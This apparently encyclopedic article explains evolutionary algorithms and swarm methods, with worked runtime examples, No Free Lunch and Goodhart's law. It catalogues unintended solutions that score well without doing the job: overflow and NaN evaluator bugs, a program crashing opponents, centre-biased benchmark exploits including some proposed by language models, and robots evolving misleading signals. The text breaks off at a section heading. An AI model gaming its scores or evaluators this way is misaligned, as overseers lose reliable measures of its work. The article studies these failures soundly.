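# Evolutionary Algorithms and Swarm Methods, and the Unintended Solutions They Produce

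## How evolutionary search works

An evolutionary algorithm searches for good solutions to a problem by copying candidate solutions, changing the copies at random and keeping the ones that score best. It is named after natural evolution but is closer to animal breeding, because a person decides what counts as good. Engineers use evolutionary algorithms for scheduling, robot movement planning, machine design and other problems where they have no exact method or the exact method would take too long to run. Alan Turing proposed a form of genetic search in 1948, and Nils Aall Barricelli was simulating evolution on a computer by 1953.

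Swarm methods are closely related to evolutionary algorithms, but they use many simple agents that persist, move and share information instead of breeding. Both kinds of search try to raise a score that stands in for what the designer wants. Since the 1990s, researchers have reported many cases in which the score rose in ways nobody had planned. Some of the results were useless, while others were sound designs that no engineer had thought of.

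### The loop

Evolution can happen wherever replication, variation and selection come together, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues argue in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers in the field. The thing that replicates can be DNA, or it can be a data structure in a computer's memory. In an algorithm the process comes down to five steps:

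1. Encode. The designer chooses a format for candidates, such as a string of bits, a list of numbers or a tree of program instructions. The algorithm then fills a first population, usually at random.
2. Score. The algorithm tests each candidate and gives it a number, its fitness.
3. Select. It draws parents from the population, favouring high scorers. Weak candidates usually keep some chance of becoming parents.
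4. Vary. It makes children from the parents by mutation (random changes to one candidate), often combined with crossover (splicing pieces of two parents together).
5. Replace. The children take the place of some or all of the old population, and the algorithm returns to step 2 until a candidate is good enough or time runs out. Many versions carry the best candidate over unchanged, so the best score never falls.

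Selection depends only on the score. If an engineer wants a bridge that is strong and possible to build, but the score measures only strength, whether a design can be built does not affect which designs survive.

Most of the vocabulary comes from biology. The genotype is the encoded description that the algorithm copies and mutates. The phenotype is what the algorithm builds from that description and tests. For a walking robot, the genotype might be a list of forty numbers and the phenotype a jointed body moving in a physics simulator. The fitness function is the rule that scores what the phenotype does. For a legged robot, Lehman and colleagues suggest scoring the distance it walks before it falls. The evaluator is everything that has to work for the score to be correct, including the fitness function, the simulator, the test cases, any measuring instruments and the surrounding code. A designer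 can think carefully about the fitness function and still assume, without checking, that the rest of the evaluator works.

Some experiments have no explicit fitness function. Their digital organisms are small programs that copy themselves and compete for processor time or memory, and selection depends on which ones reproduce.

### Three families

Several groups independently invented this loop in the 1950s and 1960s and developed it separately for about fifteen years, so the field has many names for similar things.

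John Holland introduced genetic algorithms in the 1960s and developed them at the University of Michigan in the 1970s. He represented candidates as strings of bits, kept large populations of them, and relied on crossover as well as mutation. He was interested mainly in adaptation itself and secondarily in solving engineering problems.

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced evolution strategies in Germany in 1964 to solve engineering problems, at first in fluid dynamics. An evolution strategy works on lists of real numbers, such as the dimensions of a part, and mutates them by adding small random amounts. In the earliest trials, they threw dice to choose the mutations, made the mutated child, and kept whichever of parent and child did better. Later versions also adjust the size of the mutations during the run.

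In genetic programming, which John Koza championed from the early 1990s, the candidates are computer programs. Koza used the language Lisp, in which a program is a tree of expressions, so crossover can cut a branch from one program and attach it to another. Some recent systems use a language model to rewrite the code.

The distinctions between the families had blurred by the 1990s, and "evolutionary algorithm" now refers to any search that repeatedly applies variation and selection to a population.

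### One generation by hand

In a simple example, an evolutionary algorithm searches strings of six bits, and the fitness of a string is the number of ones in it. The best possible string is 111111, with a fitness of 6. The first population holds four strings whose fitnesses add up to 10. The algorithm selects parents in proportion to fitness, so a string with a fitness of 4 has a 4/10 chance of being selected at each draw.

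| String | Score | Chance per draw | Expected copies in four draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101000 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 110110 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 000100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 011010 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Selection alone raises the average score. The population averages 2.5, while a selected parent averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.0. However, selection cannot produce anything new.

Suppose the draw picks 110110 and 011010. Cutting both after the third bit and swapping the tails gives the children 110010 and 011110, which score 3 and 4. The children have seven ones in total, as their parents did, because crossover only moves ones between strings. A mutation then flips the first bit of 011110 to give 111110, which scores 5, more than any string in the starting population.

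That flip was lucky. The string 011110 has four ones and two zeros, so a random flip is twice as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Bad flips do little lasting damage because selection tends to remove them in the next round, while good ones spread. Mutation is also necessary here because all four strings in the table end in 0, so crossover alone can never produce anything better than 111110.

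So far the score matches the goal. But if the programmer lets mutation add or delete a bit and leaves the fitness function unchanged, adding a 1 always raises the score and adding a 0 doesn't lower it. A fourteen-bit string that alternates between 1 and 0 scores 7, which beats the 6 scored by 111111. The strings in the population will keep getting longer, with zeros still in them, until they reach the limit of the computer's memory. If the programmer wanted a string without zeros, these strings fail despite their high scores, even though the algorithm worked correctly.

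Scoring the fraction of ones instead of the count does not fix the problem, because the one-bit string "1" then gets a perfect score and deleting bits becomes as good a strategy as correcting them. A designer who wants six ones has to specify that number in the scoring rule.

### Why selection beats guessing

The simplest alternative to evolutionary search is to draw whole strings at random until one is right. If the target is a single string of n bits, each try succeeds with probability 1 in 2^n, so the search takes 2^n tries on average, as Doerr notes in *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018). For n = 100, that is about 1.3 × 10^30 tries, which would take a machine checking a billion strings a second about 40 trillion years.

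The simplest evolutionary algorithm, which theorists call the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, has one parent and one child. It starts from a random string of n bits. At each step it copies the parent, flipping each bit independently with probability 1/n, and the child replaces the parent if it scores at least as well. When the score is the number of ones in the string, theorists call the problem OneMax.

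When i zeros are left, the string can improve by flipping exactly one of them and leaving the other n − 1 bits alone. A particular zero flips with probability 1/n, and the other bits all stay the same with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 1/e (e is about 2.718). Any of the i zeros could be the one that flips, so the chance of improvement at each step is at least i/(en), and the average wait for an improvement is at most en/i steps.

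The parent never gets worse, so the algorithm has to wait at most once at each value of i. Adding the waits for i = 1, 2, ..., n gives an average total of at most

e·n·H(n), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n.

For n = 100, H(n) is about 5.19 and the bound is about 1,410 steps. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017) gives the general form of this argument, called the method of fitness levels. The method sorts the candidates into levels of increasing score, finds a lower limit on the chance of leaving each level, and adds up the waits.

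The true average is lower still, since a random string starts with about half its bits right and a single step can fix two zeros at once. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives a sharper formula, which puts the average at roughly 1,070 steps for n = 100. Doerr's tail bound implies that at most one run in a hundred needs more than about 2,500 steps. Progress slows as fewer zeros remain. The bound on the average wait for an improvement is five or six steps with fifty zeros left and 272 steps with one left.

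All of this advantage comes from partial credit. A string with 61 ones scores higher than one with 60, so the algorithm can keep each small improvement. Doerr also analyses a family of functions, called jump functions, where the partial credit stops just short of the goal. With 100 bits and a gap of five, the score rises with the number of ones up to 95, collapses for strings with 96 to 99 ones, and reaches its maximum at 100. A parent with 95 ones has to flip all five remaining zeros in a single step without changing any other bit, which takes about 26 billion steps on average.

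The algorithm can fail for reasons other than an obvious gap. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (1998), in *On the Analysis of the (1 + 1) Evolutionary Algorithm*, proved that it solves every linear function (a weighted sum of the bits) in an average time of order n ln n. They also gave a polynomial of degree two, and a function with only one peak, on which it needs exponential time, contrary to what several other researchers had expected.

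The same arithmetic applies to exploits. A search is likely to find one if each small step toward it raises fitness, as each extra 1 does in the growing strings, or if the exploit is only a few lucky mutations away from something already in the population. A loophole that takes many mutations to reach, with no gain in fitness along the way, may remain in the evaluator for years without any run finding it.

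### No free lunch

Selection does much better than guessing on OneMax, but Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that it does not have even a small advantage on every problem. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, thinks that a vague belief in such an advantage was perhaps once common in the field.

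Their setting is a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. A problem, f, is any assignment of scores to candidates, however arbitrary. An algorithm chooses the next candidate on the basis of the scores it has seen so far, and only visits to new candidates count. Let d be the sequence of scores that an algorithm sees in its first m visits. Then for any two algorithms A and B,

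Σ P(d | f, m, A) = Σ P(d | f, m, B),

where both sums run over all possible problems f. Any measure of performance that depends only on the scores seen therefore has the same average for A as for B. One of the two can be random search, or even an algorithm that heads downhill when the aim is to climb.

A small example shows why. There are four strings of two bits, and if each scores either 0 or 1, there are sixteen possible problems. Suppose an algorithm has evaluated three of the strings. Two problems fit those scores, one where the fourth string scores 0 and one where it scores 1. The first three scores therefore carry no information about the fourth, and the same holds at every earlier stage, so over all sixteen problems, a rule that uses earlier scores to choose the next string gains nothing.

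The No Free Lunch theorem limits practice less than its reputation suggests, because some algorithms can still outperform others on the problems people have. Even if every score is 0 or 1, there are 2^(2^100) possible problems on strings of 100 bits, and most are patternless tables of numbers that no one will ever want to optimise. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes that assuming all problems are equally likely is only a tool of proof, and that the theorems are in no way an argument for it. Wolpert considers the most important result to be that an algorithm does well to the extent that its way of searching matches the problems it is used on.

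The result can also hold for smaller sets of problems. A later, sharpened version, which McDermott reviews, applies to any set that is closed under permutation, meaning that if it contains one problem, it also contains every reshuffling of the same scores over the same candidates. OneMax gives the four two-bit strings the scores 0, 1, 1 and 2, which can be assigned to the strings in twelve ways. Averaged over all twelve, every algorithm performs equally well, but hill climbing can beat guessing on OneMax alone without contradicting the theorem. The converse also holds, so algorithms can differ in average performance on any set that lacks some of its own reshufflings. Researchers have shown that common problem types lack some of theirs, including the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour through a list of cities.

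Researchers disagree somewhat about how reassuring this is. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* concludes that nobody should expect the necessary conditions to hold. McDermott agrees, but faults a probabilistic argument that researchers have used for this conclusion, which treats the distribution of real problems as if it had been drawn at random from all possible distributions. Wolpert objects that knowing real problems are not uniformly distributed does not tell anyone which algorithm to use on them. McDermott in effect replies that decades of trial and error have already fitted the standard algorithms to the problems people care about. That seems plausible, but it is hard to test because McDermott does not try to define that set of problems.

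The no free lunch theorem has limited bearing on unintended solutions because it takes the fitness function as given. Wolpert and Macready define performance as a function of the scores an algorithm has obtained. An algorithm can therefore perform extremely well on a fitness function that poorly captures what its designer wanted.

### When the score comes apart from the goal

Economists encountered this problem before computer scientists did. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The common version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the rewording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. In evolutionary search, the fitness function is a measure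 that becomes a target as soon as the run starts.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, lists four mechanisms, two of which are especially useful here. In regressional Goodhart, the score is the true quality plus some error, so the candidate with the highest score probably has a favourable error as well as high quality, and its true quality will be somewhat lower than its score. Extremal Goodhart is more serious. Strong optimisation can push the search beyond the range where score and goal go together, and a weaker search may give no hint that this can happen. The bit strings are an example, because counting ones is a perfect measure when every string has six bits and fails only when the search can reach longer strings.

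The extent of the damage depends on the error in the measure. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error, and study how the average of G among candidates scoring above a threshold m changes as m rises. If G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 1, the average of G grows like 0.8m. The correlation between score and goal among the selected candidates still falls toward zero, but they call this case benign because raising the score keeps improving the goal.

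In their other worked case, the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous values are rare but not negligible. Large discrepancies also tend to occur with small values of the goal. The average of G then falls toward zero as the threshold rises. With one natural choice of the tail, doubling the threshold cuts the average to a quarter. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same progression in general terms: as the tail of the discrepancy grows heavier relative to that of the goal, optimisation goes from useful to useless to harmful.

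This mathematics is probably only suggestive for evolutionary search, because it concerns picking the top scorers from a fixed distribution, whereas an evolutionary algorithm keeps producing new candidates near the old winners. Majka and El-Mhamdi also point out that in practice nobody can observe the goal or the discrepancy directly. Still, the mathematics suggests that an imperfect measure does not always ruin a search. A score that is slightly off everywhere may do little harm, while one that is accurate nearly everywhere can wreck a run if it is wildly wrong in one region the search can reach.

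### Kinds of unintended solution

An unintended solution is a candidate that scores well in a way the designer did not foresee. If it fails to do the intended job, it is an exploit, which much recent work calls reward hacking. Exploits arise from two faults that need different fixes.

One fault is misspecified fitness, in which the evaluator correctly computes a measure that doesn't capture what the designer wanted. The growing bit strings are one example, and Lehman and colleagues describe another involving a lens system. An evolutionary algorithm found a design that performed twice as well as two families of designs that an earlier paper had identified as probably optimal. The design met every formal requirement but contained a lens more than 20 metres thick. No one had specified a maximum thickness, presumably because the need for one would be obvious to an optical engineer.

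The other is an evaluator bug, where the rule may be sound but an error in the simulator, test or measuring code gives a candidate a score it should not get. In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that favoured low mechanical stress. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's storage and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a landing with no stress. A similar bug can occur with the bit strings. Under the repaired rule, which divides the number of ones by the length, an empty string scores zero divided by zero. Standard floating-point arithmetic returns a special value, "not a number", and any test of whether that value is smaller than another is false. An algorithm that discards a child only when it scores less than its parent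 will therefore keep the empty string.

A valid surprise, by contrast, does the intended job in a way the designer had not thought of. An example is a delivery schedule that gets the parcels delivered and saves fuel by using an order of stops no dispatcher would have tried. Nobody can tell a valid surprise from an exploit by the score alone, since both score unexpectedly well. Somebody has to check whether what the candidate does is what they wanted.

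Some cases fit more than one of these kinds. In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by requesting a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. Lehman and colleagues classify this as a bug, and the opponents' programs did have one. But the tournament counted wins correctly under its own rules, so it would be just as fair to say that winning was the wrong thing to reward in a contest meant to test play. A designer who only wanted to win might call it a valid surprise.

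Lehman and colleagues think that a mismatch between the intended selection criterion and the actual one is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers. They are well placed to judge this, but their collection cannot confirm it, because they chose its 32 stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" and people had no reason to submit uneventful runs.

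## Ant colonies and particle swarms: how swarm methods differ from evolution

The two best-known swarm methods are ant colony optimisation, used mostly for routes and schedules, and particle swarm optimisation, which adjusts lists of numbers. Both date from the 1990s. A swarm can in principle produce the same kinds of unintended solution as an evolutionary algorithm. But the best-documented case is unusual because the swarm algorithm itself exploits the benchmark.

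### Ant colony optimisation

Some ants are almost blind, yet their colonies find short paths between nest and food. A moving ant leaves a trail of pheromone, a chemical that other ants detect and tend to follow. When an obstacle splits a path in two, the first ants to arrive go left or right at random. Ants that take the shorter branch get past the obstacle sooner, so pheromone builds up faster there. More ants then follow that branch and add to its pheromone.

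Marco Dorigo turned this into an optimisation method in his doctoral thesis of 1992. Dorigo, Maniezzo and Colorni (1996), in *The Ant System*, applied it to the travelling salesman problem. Each artificial ant starts in a town and builds a complete tour, one town at a time. From town i it goes to town j with probability

p(i, j) = τ(i, j)^α · η(i, j)^β / Σ τ(i, k)^α · η(i, k)^β,

where τ is the amount of pheromone on a road, η is 1 divided by the road's length, and the sum runs over every town k that the ant has not yet visited. The exponents α and β set how much the trail and the distance count. If α is 0, the ants ignore the trail and simply favour nearby towns. Each ant carries a list of the towns it has visited and cannot return to them, so every tour is legal.

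Once all the ants have finished, the program updates each road:

τ(i, j) ← ρ · τ(i, j) + Σ Q / L.

The sum covers the ants that used the road, L is the length of an ant's whole tour, and Q is a constant. In this paper ρ is the share of the old trail that remains, so 1 − ρ evaporates. Many later texts use ρ for the share that evaporates.

Suppose two routes join a nest to food, one 10 units long and the other 20. Both start with a pheromone level of 1, half of it evaporates each round, and each ant deposits 10 divided by the length of its route. One ant takes each route. The short trail becomes 0.5 + 10/10 = 1.5 and the long one 0.5 + 10/20 = 1.0. With α = 1 and β = 0, the next ant takes the short route with probability 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. If the next ten ants split six to four, the trails become 0.75 + 6 = 6.75 and 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, and the probability of taking the short route rises to 0.73.

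The same feedback can amplify an accident. If the first two ants had both taken the long route, the trails would have been 0.5 and 1.5, and the next ant would have taken the short route only a quarter of the time. Evaporation helps the colony recover, because old trails fade unless ants renew them, but it is not always enough. With α set to 5 and β to 2 on a problem with 30 towns, Dorigo and colleagues found that after about 2,500 rounds every ant was following the same tour, so the search had in effect stopped.

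They also compared three rules for depositing pheromone. In the first two, an ant marks each road as it crosses it, either with a fixed amount or with more on shorter roads. In the third, the rule above, the ant waits until it knows the length of its whole tour. Over ten runs on the 30-town problem, the average tour lengths were 426.7, 427.3 and 424.3 respectively. The gap is under one per cent, but Dorigo and colleagues give a convincing explanation for it, which is that only the third rule uses information about the final result. A short road can easily belong to a long tour, so rewarding short roads is a slightly misspecified way to get short tours.

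The method was a respectable but unremarkable optimiser. Given an hour on a personal computer of the time, it found tours averaging 420.4 in length on a version of this problem with rounded distances. Two other general-purpose methods, tabu search and simulated annealing, averaged 420.6 and 459.8. Lin-Kernighan, a specialised travelling salesman method, found tours just as good in far less time.

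### Particle swarm optimisation

*Particle Swarm Optimization* (1995), by the social psychologist James Kennedy and the electrical engineer Russell Eberhart, describes an algorithm that began as a simulation of a flock of birds looking for a cornfield. Each simulated bird stored the best place it had visited and had access to the best place any bird had visited. Kennedy and Eberhart then removed parts of the simulation to see which ones the search needed. Matching the velocity of the nearest neighbour slowed the search slightly, so they dropped that rule, and the result looked more like a swarm than a flock.

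Each particle is a candidate solution with a position x and a velocity v. In the form that is now standard, the update is

v ← w·v + c₁·r₁·(p − x) + c₂·r₂·(g − x), then x ← x + v.

Here p is the best position this particle has found, g is the best position the swarm has found, and r₁ and r₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1. The inertia weight w sets how much of the old velocity carries over, and c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the two pulls. The 1995 version set both c₁ and c₂ to 2 and had no inertia weight, which Yuhui Shi and Eberhart added in 1998.

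Take a swarm that is minimising x², with one particle at x = 4 moving at v = 1. Its own best position is 3 and the swarm's best is 0. With an inertia of 0.7, both pulls at 1.5 and random draws of 0.5 and 0.4,

v = 0.7 × 1 + 1.5 × 0.5 × (3 − 4) + 1.5 × 0.4 × (0 − 4) = 0.7 − 0.75 − 2.4 = −2.45,

so the particle moves to 4 − 2.45 = 1.55. Its score improves from 16 to about 2.4, and 1.55 replaces 3 as its own best. If the next two draws are the same, its velocity becomes −2.645 and it lands at −1.095, on the far side of the minimum.

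Kennedy and Eberhart credit much of the method's success to this overshooting, which carries particles into regions that no particle has tried. When they removed the momentum term, the swarm became poor at finding the best point overall. In another variant, they replaced the two pulls with a single pull towards the midpoint between p and g, and the swarm tended to converge there whether or not it was a good solution.

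How quickly a discovery spreads through a particle swarm depends on which particles share information. If every particle has access to the swarm's best position, a good position found by one affects all of them at the next step. In a ring, where each particle exchanges information with only two neighbours, discoveries spread slowly. This slows convergence but also makes the whole swarm less likely to settle on the first decent point.

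### Where the boundary lies

Evolutionary algorithms replace candidates with offspring, but a particle swarm keeps the same particles throughout. A particle with a bad score stays in the swarm and moves to a new position, based partly on what other particles have found.

This distinction is useful, but neither of the original swarm algorithms fits it perfectly. Dorigo's ants hardly persist. After each tour the program empties an ant's list of visited towns, and its last tour affects its next one only through the pheromone, a shared record that does persist. A particle swarm contains something close to selection, if the stored best positions are treated as the population. Each round, every particle produces a new point, which replaces its stored best only if it scores better. The simple evolutionary algorithm with one parent and one child has nearly the same rule. Kennedy and Eberhart compared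 the pull towards p and g to crossover, and placed their method somewhere between genetic algorithms and evolutionary programming, another evolutionary method.

Differential evolution, which Rainer Storn and Kenneth Price developed in the mid-1990s, is harder to place. For each candidate x, it picks three other members of the population, a, b and c, and computes

y = a + F·(b − c),

where F is a constant, often between 0.5 and 1. It then copies some of the coordinates of y into a duplicate of x, and the result takes the place of x if it scores at least as well. For a problem with one number, if a = 2, b = 5, c = 3 and F = 0.5, the new point is 3. The steps are large while the population is spread out and shrink as it gathers together, without anyone setting their size. That resembles a swarm, and so does the way each candidate competes only with its own predecessor. But children do displace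 parents, and nothing persists apart from the current candidates, so it seems right to call it an evolutionary algorithm, as its name does.

Whether a method is evolutionary or swarm-based matters little for unintended solutions. If a solution gets a falsely high score, the search will concentrate around it, whether through offspring, pheromone or the movement of particles.

### The dispute over animal names

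The success of ants and particles encouraged imitators. Researchers have since published algorithms named after wolves, whales, bats, moths, cuckoos, jazz musicians and the flow of water to the sea. Sörensen (2013), in *Metaheuristics*, argued that most of them rename existing ideas. ("Metaheuristic" is the general term for a recipe for building approximate optimisers, and covers both evolutionary and swarm methods.)

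Sörensen's main example is harmony search, which Zong Woo Geem and colleagues introduced in 2001. A "harmony" is a candidate solution, a "note" is one of its numbers and the "harmony memory" is a population. Dennis Weyland had argued in 2010 that harmony search, without the musical terms, is a special case of an evolution strategy from 1973, and Sörensen agreed. The criticism made little difference to the method's popularity. A Google Scholar search for its name returned just over 500 results in 2010 and almost 3,000 two years later.

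Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022), in *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms*, broke six highly cited methods down into their components. They concluded that five reuse ideas from particle swarm optimisation and the sixth, the antlion optimiser, reuses ideas from evolution strategies. The grey wolf optimiser, which had more than 8,000 citations by then, ranks its best solutions as alpha, beta and delta wolves. In mathematical terms, it computes central points among good solutions and moves candidates towards them.

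Geem replied to Weyland that harmony search was not equivalent to an evolution strategy, and said he had looked for the supposedly identical method on Wikipedia without finding it. Sörensen understandably found this unconvincing. Other defenders have argued that the two algorithms differ in structure. For example, harmony search can draw on its entire memory to build one new solution, while a typical genetic algorithm combines two parents. They can also point to engineering problems that the method has handled well. Sörensen answers this last point from his own review of work on water networks, Geem's main field. He found that researchers had tried many elaborate methods on three or four small test networks, and that none beat a simple procedure that can be described in one paragraph.

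Another common defence is that there is always room for a new algorithm because, by the no free lunch theorem, no algorithm is best on every problem. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues call this a misunderstanding. The same argument would justify random search just as well.

The critics are not neutral, since one of them, Dorigo, invented ant colony optimisation, which they hold up as a good use of metaphor. But Sörensen, who did not invent it, also credits it with adding new ideas. The critics can also cite the inventors of biogeography-based optimisation, who later showed that it was a generalisation of a known genetic algorithm. In 2022 Campelo, Aranha and colleagues published an open letter asking journals to stop accepting such papers, and more than 90 researchers signed it. In *Beyond metaphors* (2026), Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo put the number of published metaphor-based algorithms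 at over 500 and conceded that the letter had not stopped the growth.

The critics' strongest point, about novelty, doesn't settle how well these methods perform, because an unoriginal algorithm can still work well. But if many of the methods are old ideas under new names, it is puzzling that so many papers report that they beat the old ideas.

### Optimisers biased towards the centre

Many standard test functions have their optimum at zero, in the exact centre of the range that the algorithm searches. The simplest is the sum of the squares of the coordinates, with each coordinate between −100 and 100. An algorithm can do very well on it by halving every coordinate at each step, without using the score. A coordinate that starts at 100 is within a millionth of zero after 27 steps. If the optimum moves to 20, the same method fails because it still converges on zero.

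Kůdela (2022), in *A critical problem in benchmarking and analysis of evolutionary computation methods*, compared seven recent methods from respected journals, all with rules that contained such a pull, with two of the oldest methods in the field. He tested them on functions whose optimum had been moved and on more advanced benchmarks. Only one of the seven was consistently better than the two older methods. Three were about as good, two did very badly, and the worst was barely better than random search.

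Kůdela then devised a test that anyone can run. In *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use* (2023), he ran 90 methods on 13 functions with 30 coordinates each, then moved every function by a tenth of its range and ran them again. The move makes the problem hardly any harder, so for an unbiased method the ratio of the new error to the old one should be close to 1. He counted a method as biased if the geometric mean of this ratio over the 13 functions was above 10. By that standard, 47 of the 90 methods were biased, the earliest of which dated from 2012.

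| Method | Year | Average ratio of errors after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm optimisation | 1995 | 0.97 |
| Differential evolution | 1997 | 0.97 |
| Ant colony optimisation, continuous version | 2008 | 0.74 |
| Bat algorithm | 2010 | 1.44 |
| Grey wolf optimiser | 2014 | 889,000 |
| Whale optimisation algorithm | 2016 | 1,870 |
| Runge Kutta optimiser | 2021 | 73,600 |

The particle swarm passes because its update rule uses positions only through differences such as p − x. If the whole problem moves, those differences stay the same, and the particles trace the same paths in the new place. Halving a coordinate, by contrast, always moves it toward zero, regardless of where the problem is.

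Critics often complain about fancy metaphors and the flaw Kůdela tests for together, but his results show that an algorithm can have one without the other. Of the six animal-themed algorithms that Camacho-Villalón and colleagues criticised, only the grey wolf and whale methods fail his test. The Runge Kutta optimiser also fails, even though its inventors presented it as a mathematical alternative to algorithms with fancy metaphors.

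A centre-biased method is an exploit, since the intended job is to find an optimum whose location nobody knows. The exploit came from the researchers' own search rather than from a swarm's run. Researchers try different rules, keep the ones that do well on the benchmark and publish them. The fault is misspecified fitness, because the benchmark measures error correctly but on functions that reward the wrong ability. This can happen without anybody cheating, and Kůdela's test cannot show whether anybody did. A programming error can have the same effect. In one genetic algorithm from 2004, a bug drew all the coordinates towards similar values, which happened to be where the benchmarks had their optima, and the method looked promising until someone noticed the bug.

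The problem was known before 2022. *A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2020) warns that many versions of genetic algorithms, particle swarms and differential evolution have exploited optima at the centre of the search space, and recommends moving the optimum. This doesn't contradict the good results in the table, which are for the basic versions. Better benchmarks reduce the advantage but may not remove it. *An Investigation of Inherent Structural Bias* (Ibehej, Juříček and Kůdela, 2025) found that centre-biased variants of differential evolution still benefit substantially from the placement of optima in BBOB, a widely used benchmark suite, especially with many coordinates and few evaluations. The effect was much weaker on functions from a rival suite. Molina, Del Ser and colleagues (2025) still list inadequate benchmarking among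 the field's core problems.

The most informative follow-up, *The LLM Proposes, the Benchmark Disposes* (Xu, Zhong and Yu, 2026), studied optimisers written by language models rather than people. Most came from evolutionary searches that selected programs by their benchmark scores. With five coordinates, the shift test found a bias in 6 of the 312 programs, compared with 149 of 325 human-designed methods. With ten coordinates, the shares were similar, at about 2 and 48 per cent.

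This may reflect the benchmarks rather than the language models. Most of the programs came from searches on benchmarks that keep the optimum away from the centre, so the shortcut would not help. To test that explanation, Xu and colleagues ran 40 searches with a single language model. In half of them the optimum was at or near the centre, and in the other half it moved at random for every run of every program. On the ten-coordinate test, 5 of the 20 final programs from the first group were biased and none from the second. The difference falls just short of statistical significance after correction, and Xu and colleagues added runs after seeing early results, so they call the finding exploratory.

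The history of each search supports the same conclusion. A biased program reached the top of the population in six of the centred searches and three of the shifted ones. Five of the six lasted to the end, but none of the three did. The language model therefore proposed the shortcut in both kinds of search, and whether it lasted seems to have depended on the benchmark, though nine cases are not many.

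Three of the five biased programs were particle swarms, and in one of them the bias came from the cap on particle velocity. The search range ran from −5 to 5, and the program capped each particle's velocity at 5. Particles often end up on the boundary, and one that sits at 5 and moves at −5 lands exactly on 0, the centre of the range. Changing the cap to 4.7 reduced the error ratio from 986 to 1.7. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards fast progress, the program's score on centred problems fell from 0.74 to 0.42, while its score on shifted problems stayed at 0.39, so the original cap had helped only by letting particles hit the centre. In another of the swarms, a bug caused a restart to reset the record of the best position to zero and then copy it into the swarm.

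Starting near the centre can also be good design, because the middle of the range is a sensible first guess when the optimum could be anywhere. One of the five biased programs was an evolution strategy that began its search there. When Xu and colleagues made it start at a random point, its score on shifted problems dropped from 0.50 to 0.23. The exploit differs in that its benefit disappears when the optimum moves.

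### Why swarms have few exploits to their name

There seem to be few published cases of an ant colony or particle swarm exploiting its own evaluator during a run. Nobody appears to have collected them as Lehman and colleagues did for digital evolution, so it is hard to tell whether such cases are rare or people just don't report them.

There are reasons to expect fewer unintended solutions from swarm methods than from evolutionary algorithms. An ant colony usually builds tours or schedules from parts that the designer has listed, and its list of visited towns rules out illegal tours before they are scored. The score is often a plain sum of distances. A particle swarm normally adjusts a fixed set of numbers within fixed limits. Many of the most surprising results in evolution come from looser formats, such as programs that can grow or bodies that can take any shape, and from complicated simulators.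 These give a search more to exploit than a swarm method has on a small, well-understood problem.

The algorithms themselves offer no protection, however. In the example with two routes, suppose someone mistypes the length of the long route as 5. Its ant now deposits 10/5 = 2, the trails become 1.5 and 2.5, and the next ant takes the worse route with probability 0.625. A particle swarm would probably have found the aircraft-brake bug too, if the overflowing forces were within its limits. Once one particle had received the false perfect score, its position would have become the swarm's best and pulled in every other particle from the next step onwards, just as a real discovery would.

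### Robots that evolved to mislead each other

Evolutionary search can also produce swarms. In 2007 Dario Floreano, Sara Mitri, Stéphane Magnenat and Laurent Keller reported an experiment with groups of robots that foraged in an arena containing a food source and a poison source. A robot scored points for being near the food and lost them for being near the poison. Each robot could switch on a blue light that the others could detect, and a small neural network controlled both its movement and its light. The researchers did not specify what the light should mean. They evolved the networks and varied whether the robots in a group were genetically similar and whether selection picked the best groups or the best individuals.

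When the robots were similar or selection worked on groups, useful signals evolved. Robots in some populations lit up near food, and in others near poison. When the robots were unrelated and selection picked individuals, they evolved to light up away from the food, and other robots still tended to approach the light. These groups collected less food than groups that could not signal.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller followed this up in 2009 with a simpler arena that had food but no poison. The robots quickly evolved to find the food, and at first they flashed at random. Their blue light was brightest around the food, where they gathered, so robots that moved towards it found food faster. But space near the food was limited, so a robot that attracted others lost points. Over later generations the robots flashed less and less near food. They never stopped completely, because as the light became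 a weaker guide to the food, a robot gained less by hiding it.

The researchers use "deception" to describe a pattern of signalling, and the term does not imply that a robot with a few dozen connections has intentions. Whether the result counts as an exploit depends on what the designer wanted. It was a valid and interesting finding about how communication evolves, but for an engineer who wanted a team that forages well, individual scores would be a misspecified fitness function, because each robot can raise its own score by lowering the team's. That engineer could instead select on the whole group's score, since misleading signals did not take over in the groups selected that way in the 2007 experiment.

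## Simulated creatures that fell over instead of walking

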